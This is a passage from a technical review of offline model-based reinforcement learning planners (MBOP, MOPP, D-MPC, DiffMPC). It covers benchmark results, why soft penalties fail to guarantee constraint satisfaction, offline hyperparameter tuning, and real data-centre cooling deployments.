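With 25,000 steps of quadruped data, MBOP hardly worked unless the poor episodes were filtered out. Oddly, it scored 960 with a fifth of the data and no filtering. The larger sample may have happened to include failures that the smaller one missed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

The same rule made performance much worse on the walker with 50,000 steps, where the top 10% is only about five episodes. The right amount of filtering varies with the task and the amount of data, and Argenson and Dulac-Arnold could compare the options because they had the simulator. Filtering also helps explain how cloning reached 973 on the quadruped from the logs of a policy at about 70% of full performance, because the cloned policy learned only from that policy's better episodes.

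### Wider search with pruning

Zhan and colleagues designed MOPP to plan less cautiously than MBOP. Its cloned policy predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each part of the action. MOPP enlarges those standard deviations, draws several candidate actions at each simulated step and keeps the one with the highest value. The value function estimates the behaviour policy's return and is trained using only logged actions.

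A wider search brings more plans that the model can't predict well, so MOPP then prunes them. For every simulated step it computes

U = max over i, j of ‖f_i(s, a) − f_j(s, a)‖²

the largest squared difference between the predictions of any two networks in the ensemble. If U reaches a threshold L at any step, MOPP drops the whole trajectory. Suppose three networks predict water temperatures of 7, 7.2 and 9 °C for the next hour. The largest difference is 2 °C, so U is 4, and with L = 2 the plan goes. If fewer than a fifth of the trajectories survive, MOPP puts back the least uncertain of the dropped ones, because the planner needs something to average. Zhan and colleagues set L from the logs, at about the 85th percentile of the uncertainty measured there.

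MOPP scored higher than MBOP on 10 of the 12 datasets in the D4RL table above. Some gains were large, such as 95.4 against 55.1 on hopper with medium-expert logs and 80.7 against 41.0 on walker2d with medium logs. Others were negligible, and on hopper with medium logs MOPP did worse (31.8 against 48.8). MOPP also scored higher on 10 of 12 datasets for the simulated hand. It still trailed MOPO on all three mixed datasets, so pruning did not remove MBOP's main weakness.

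MOPP also uses more expressive networks than MBOP, so these scores don't isolate the effect of pruning. Zhan and colleagues tested pruning separately on walker2d with medium-expert logs. Moderately wide sampling worked better than very narrow sampling, and pruning improved it further. Performance collapsed with very wide sampling, because most trajectories were bad and the planner had to restore some that it had pruned.

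### Later planners

TD3+BC, a simpler method, soon did better than both on many of these tasks. It uses no dynamics model, just a standard online algorithm with an added term that pulls the policy towards the logged actions. *d3rlpy* (2021), which describes a software library for offline RL, reports scores for TD3+BC on the first release of the D4RL logs, the one MBOP used. They average about 53 over the twelve datasets, compared with 38 for MBOP. TD3+BC scored higher on nine of the datasets. MBOP scored higher on halfcheetah with medium and medium-expert logs, and on walker2d with random logs.

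Planning has improved since then too. Zhou, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model Predictive Control*, name MBOP as the original inspiration for their method, D-MPC. D-MPC replaces MBOP's networks with diffusion models, which generate an output by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. One model proposes whole sequences of actions, and another predicts the whole sequence of states that would follow each one. The planner scores each pair of sequences and takes the first action of the best pair, without averaging. A diffusion model can propose 6 °C on one draw and 12 °C on the next, whereas MBOP's cloned policy would predict 9 °C.

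Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores on the medium and mixed logs of the three runners, and tested versions between MBOP and D-MPC:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| MBOP, as published | 33.1 |
| Diffusion model proposes one action at a time; simpler planner; ordinary one-step dynamics model | 52.9 |
| Diffusion model proposes whole action sequences | 57.1 |
| Diffusion model also predicts whole state sequences (D-MPC) | 66.0 |

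The first step looks like the biggest, but it partly compares two different tests. The 33.1 comes from the old MBOP table, and D4RL has reissued its datasets. Scores on the old and new versions can differ a lot. In Argenson and Dulac-Arnold's own tests, MBOP beat plain cloning on five of these six datasets, yet cloning averages 41.9 in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. Either the cloning got much better or the logs changed. A large first step would still fit the idea that MBOP suffers from averaging different behaviours. On hopper with mixed logs, D-MPC scored 92.5 and MBOP 12.4.

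The later steps are more trustworthy because Zhou and colleagues ran all those versions themselves. Switching to a diffusion model that still predicts one state at a time raised the average by less than a point. Predicting whole sequences added about eight or nine points, since it avoids feeding each prediction's error into the next.

DiffMPC, which Deb, Wright and Banerjee (2026) introduce in *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models*, departs further from MBOP. It starts with a policy and a value function from ReBRAC, a strong offline RL method that also keeps its policy near the logged actions. At every control step, DiffMPC uses a diffusion model of the dynamics to simulate what the policy would do next, then adjusts the policy's weights to increase the predicted return before acting. On the nine runner datasets without random logs, it averages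 94.4, about twice MBOP's 47.8.

Planning accounts for only a small part of that lead. On a larger set of 15 datasets, ReBRAC averages 93.9 without planning, and DiffMPC raises this to 98.5. DiffMPC takes about 200 milliseconds of computing per step, compared with 0.4 for the policy alone. Planning added more on D4RL's maze tasks, where a four-legged robot earns a reward only when it reaches a goal, raising the average from 77.6 to 85.1.

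DiffMPC keeps MBOP's overall structure but changes most of its components. It replaces the cloned policy with one trained for high reward, and its value function uses bootstrapping, which Argenson and Dulac-Arnold deliberately avoided. MBOP is now mainly a historical baseline on these tasks.

D4RL's runner tasks are also no longer very useful for comparing good methods, because average scores are near the expert's 100. The largest mazes are still useful for this, since DiffMPC scores 66 and 67 on them. High scores on D4RL are little evidence that a method would work on a cooling plant. *NeoRL* (2021) argues that a gap remains between both collections and real-world conditions. According to *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the benchmarks have too few systems that behave partly at random, and almost none that change over time, as a wearing pump does.

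*AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) criticizes existing datasets as small and synthetic, and offers over a million games of the strategy game StarCraft II, mostly between amateurs. It is much harder to clone a good policy from the logs of so many players with different habits than from those of the single, consistent operator Argenson and Dulac-Arnold had in mind.

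## New goals, safety constraints and use on real systems

One of Argenson and Dulac-Arnold's main reasons for using planning was that an operator can change a planner's goal while it is running. Benchmark scores don't measure this flexibility. MOPO can also work towards a new reward, but only after training a new policy.

### Changing the goal without retraining

The operator writes a function f_obj that scores any state. For the cooling plant, it might return 0 when the hall is below 24 °C and −2 when it is above. MBOP adds up these scores over the predicted states of each simulated trajectory n, which gives R′_n = Σ f_obj(s_t), and includes the total in the weights:

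T_t = Σ exp(κR_n + κ_obj R′_n) A_{n,t} / Σ exp(κR_n + κ_obj R′_n)

The setting κ_obj determines how much the new objective counts. The learned networks stay as they are.

In the valve example, the three trajectories had returns of 10, 9 and 7, and with κ = 1 the valve setting was 0.39. Suppose the first trajectory now overheats the hall for two hours and gets a penalty of −4. With κ_obj = 1, the exponents become 6, 9 and 7, and the weights become 0.04, 0.84 and 0.11. The valve setting drops to about 0.14.

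Argenson and Dulac-Arnold tried this on three simulated machines. On the cart-pole, they penalised the cart for entering one half of the track. The cart stayed in the other half and still scored above 750, compared with about 846 for the best unconstrained version.

On the quadruped, Argenson and Dulac-Arnold set κ to 0 to remove the original reward, and gave the robot the goal of moving forwards, backwards, left or right. The robot's heading changed considerably, but it remained biased towards walking forwards, as in the logs. They attribute this bias to both the cloned policy and the value function. But setting κ to 0 removes the value function from the formula, so the cloned policy is the more likely cause, because every candidate action is a forward-walking action plus some noise. They suggest leaving out the cloned policy for new goals when there is plenty of data.

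The third test penalised the walker for raising its torso above a certain height. The walker stayed below the limit about 80% of the time, with a reward of 730. This was better than the behaviour policy's result, but the walker still broke the limit on roughly 200 steps in a 1,000-step episode.

### Why a penalty is not a guarantee

The abstract of "Model-Based Offline Planning" presents these tests as evidence that MBOP can "respect environmental constraints". In their 2019 paper on the nine challenges, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues had described safety more strictly, as a *constrained Markov decision process*:

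maximise R(π) subject to C^k(π) ≤ V_k, for k = 1, …, K

Here R(π) is the policy's return, C^k(π) is the total cost it incurs under constraint k, and V_k is the most the owner will accept. If V_k is 0, the policy may never violate that constraint. To evaluate a controller, they propose counting the violations of each constraint separately, because a single total would not distinguish 100 hours of slightly humid air from 100 hours of overheating.

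MBOP doesn't solve this problem, because a high enough return can outweigh its penalty. If the first trajectory in the valve example had a return of 14 instead of 10, the penalty of −4 would bring it back to 10 and the valve would return to 0.39. A larger κ_obj would prevent that. But the planner always chooses an action, even when it has found no safe one. If all three trajectories broke the limit and each lost the same amount, the penalties would cancel out and the valve would again go to 0.39, however large κ_obj was.

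Averaging can also turn two safe plans into an unsafe one. Suppose a robot is heading for an obstacle, and two equally good trajectories avoid it by steering to −0.5 and 0.5. Their average is 0, which would take the robot straight into the obstacle. MBOP doesn't simulate the averaged plan before carrying it out.

Another weakness is that R′ covers only the simulated steps. The value function at the end of a trajectory estimates later rewards but doesn't include later penalties. For the ordinary walker task, the tuned horizon was mostly four to eight steps, or 0.1 to 0.2 seconds. With such a short plan, a machine with momentum may be unable to avoid a violation by the time it appears in the simulation.

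The penalty also depends on the model predicting violations correctly. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that violations are likely to be very rare in real logs, so the model may be least reliable near the limit. The walker test was easier in this respect because the behaviour policy often exceeded the height limit, so the logs contained many examples from both sides of it.

### Learning limits from safe logs

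Current research on safe offline RL usually builds the constraints into training. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) describes a common version, which caps the expected cost and keeps the policy close to the behaviour policy. A cap on the average still allows some episodes to exceed the limit if others stay far enough below it. *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) aims for a cost of exactly zero instead.

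Many of these methods need examples of violations to learn from. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses logs that contain few or none. For example, if a human stops a robot whenever it is about to hit something, the log ends in a state that violates no constraint, even though the robot would otherwise have crashed a moment later. A learner that treats all logged states as equally safe will miss this danger.

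Their method, PROCO, also learns an ensemble of dynamics models from logs. A large language model turns a written description of the constraint into a cost function, which it is told to make stricter than the description. PROCO checks this function against the safe logs and up to 100 unsafe examples. It then simulates trajectories from the logged states, keeps those that end in violations, and uses them to learn which states lead to violations. When the networks disagree, PROCO uses the worst of their predictions, whereas MBOP averages its reward predictions.

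Xue and colleagues tested PROCO on 17 simulated tasks after removing the unsafe data from the logs. FISOR, an existing safe offline method, met their safety threshold on none of the tasks by itself and on 15 when combined with PROCO. Adding PROCO reduced FISOR's average cost from 10.7 to 0.6, but also reduced its average reward from 0.50 to 0.14. The threshold allowed some violations, so the 15 successes were not all violation-free. Longer simulations made safety worse on the navigation tasks, where the dynamics were harder to learn.

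### Planning a way back to familiar states

Dulac-Arnold later helped adapt MBOP's planner to a different problem, recovering when a robot leaves the states it knows. Cideron, Tabanpour and colleagues (2023), in *Get Back Here*, propose a method called POIR for learning from expert demonstrations that contain no rewards. POIR creates its own reward, which is high when the robot is close to what the expert did. The simplest version is

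r(s) = −min over s_e of ‖s − s_e‖

where s_e ranges over the states in the demonstrations. If the expert's logs contain water temperatures of 7 and 8 °C, a predicted 8.5 °C gets −0.5 and a predicted 14 °C gets −6. Two other versions penalise disagreement, either between the cloned policies or between the dynamics models. These supply the kind of uncertainty penalty that MBOP lacks.

POIR plans much as MBOP does, but it carries out the first action of the single best trajectory, so it can't average two safe plans into an unsafe one.

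Cideron and colleagues used 200 human demonstrations for each of three simulated robot-arm tasks, then started the arm further from its usual position. On the task of putting a can in a bin, POIR did about as well as plain cloning when the arm started in its usual positions, and its success rate was 20–30% higher when the arm started in moderately unfamiliar ones. The cloned policy would miss the object and carry on as if holding it, while POIR would try to grasp it again. Without the cloned policy to guide its search, POIR never succeeded.

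POIR rewards returning to familiar states, which is only as safe as those states are. If the logs include states from just before a human had to step in, POIR rewards returning to those too.

### Choosing the settings

MBOP's networks learn "without ever interacting with the system", as its abstract says, but its settings, such as κ, σ and the planning horizon, were probably not chosen that way. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold ran a grid search for each dataset and don't name the score they used to choose the settings. They set aside 10% of the data for validation, but prediction error on that data can't have decided these settings, because changing them doesn't change the networks. They also say that off-policy evaluation and offline selection of settings are outside the paper's scope, and they judge sensitivity to the settings by the return in the simulator. So simulator returns almost certainly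 guided the choice. On a real system, each setting tried this way would need a trial run.

This matters less if many settings work. On the three RL Unplugged tasks, MBOP performed consistently over wide ranges of κ and horizon, and got much worse only near the extremes. But an owner would still need a way to find the right range, since suitable values of κ depend on the scale of the rewards.

Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue that offline methods in general depend on undocumented online tuning. They propose two remedies, SOReL and TOReL.

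SOReL treats each network in an ensemble as a possible model of the real system. It trains a policy to do well across these models and runs the policy in each one. The median return is its forecast of the policy's return on the real system, and the spread of returns indicates how uncertain that forecast is.

SOReL chooses the model's settings using a measure called the posterior information loss (PIL). For the usual kind of model, the PIL is the squared error of the ensemble's average prediction plus the disagreement between the ensemble's members. Both terms should be small and about equal. Suppose three networks predict water temperatures of 7.0, 7.2 and 7.4 °C, but the logged temperature is 9 °C. The squared error is 3.24, but the variance of the predictions is only 0.03 because the networks agree closely on a wrong prediction.

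Fellows and colleagues prove that the PIL limits *regret*, the return lost by not having the best possible policy:

regret ≤ 2R_max · max over π of √(1 − exp(−PIL_π / (1 − γ)))

R_max is the largest possible regret, so the bound is useful only if the square root is below one half. With γ = 0.99, the PIL would have to be below about 0.003 for every policy, including policies that go far outside the logs. In practice, SOReL estimates the error term on logged data, so the estimate doesn't measure the model's error outside that data. There, SOReL relies on disagreement between the networks as a warning.

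SOReL's forecasts were good in simulation. Its average error was 120 on halfcheetah and 70 on hopper, compared with 470 and 550 for fitted Q-evaluation, a standard form of off-policy evaluation. The halfcheetah figure covers only the datasets on which the two parts of the PIL were well balanced. Fellows and colleagues had also collected data with broad coverage, which a cautiously run plant usually lacks.

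TOReL uses the same approach to choose settings for other algorithms, and only needs to rank those settings correctly. Its predictions had a strong and statistically significant correlation with real returns on 18 of 28 tuning tasks. For the offline method ReBRAC, an online tuner needed 5,000 to 36,000 steps on the system to match TOReL's choices on four tasks, and didn't match them on a fifth.

Fellows and colleagues tested TOReL with four algorithms, but not with MBOP. It might be less reliable with MBOP because a learned model would be used both to make the plans and to grade them. An error that led the planner to choose a plan could also raise that plan's grade.

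### From simulation to hardware

A planner also has to choose actions quickly enough to control a real system. MBOP could produce 106 actions per second on the walker with a horizon of 4. The main text gives 40 per second at a horizon of 40, while the appendix gives the same speed at a horizon of 16. The main text and appendix list different hardware, but their figures for cloning and for horizon 4 are identical, so one of them probably contains a mistake. The appendix is more plausible, because its figures imply that each simulated step takes a little over a millisecond. At that rate, a horizon of 40 would give about 17 actions per second.

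Any of these speeds is fast enough for a cooling plant that changes its settings every few minutes. Argenson and Dulac-Arnold suggest training a separate policy to replace the planner for fast, low-level control of a robot. They did not run tests on a robot, though their appendix describes such tests as upcoming work. POIR, which ran at 5 to 10 actions per second, was also tested only in simulation.

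Other researchers have used offline RL on real machines. In *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (2023), Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues released logs for two object-handling tasks and let other teams run their own learned policies on the real robot. DeepThermal, a controller used in Chinese power plants, was designed for constrained decision processes, according to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*.

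*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, describes the closest match to Dulac-Arnold's original example. Zhan and Zhu, who also helped develop MOPP, worked with their colleagues to train a controller on the logs of a commercial data centre in China. The controller set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit in two server rooms. Like MBOP, it used a learned dynamics model, but it used the model to give the policy a better representation of the data rather than to plan. Its safety term was also a soft penalty, which rose smoothly as the temperature approached and passed the limit.

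Over 2,000 hours of operation in 2024, the team observed no safety violations and reported energy savings of 14–21%. These savings are in the energy used by the air-cooling units relative to the servers, and exclude the chillers that supply the cold water. The controller tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which can shift some of the energy use to the chillers. The largest savings came from comparing a few days in October and November with a baseline from May. In a fairer comparison, the learned controller and the old one each ran four units for two consecutive weeks in summer, and the learned controller was more efficient at every server load.

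The data centre's operator at first let the team control only four of the 11 units in a room, then six, and finally all of them. For riskier comparisons, the team built a small test room with 22 servers and one cooling unit. Offline training had removed the risk of exploration, but the first deployment was still risky. In the test room, the widely used offline algorithm CQL saved energy but let the air get too warm.

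Such deployments are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from real use has not kept up with the algorithms. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes criticism that Google's claim of a 40% reduction in cooling energy lacked peer review and reproducibility. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes training in a simulator instead, combining historical data with simulated conditions that the data centres have not yet experienced.

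*LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, sets out a more gradual path to deployment. After training in simulation, the controller would move to a small physical test system and then to "shadow mode" in a real data centre, where the new controller reads the live sensors and computes its decisions while the existing one continues to run the plant. Engineers can spot a strange recommendation, such as 14 °C water on a hot afternoon, without any risk. But they can't observe how the plant would have responded to it, so they still need a model or a cautious live trial.
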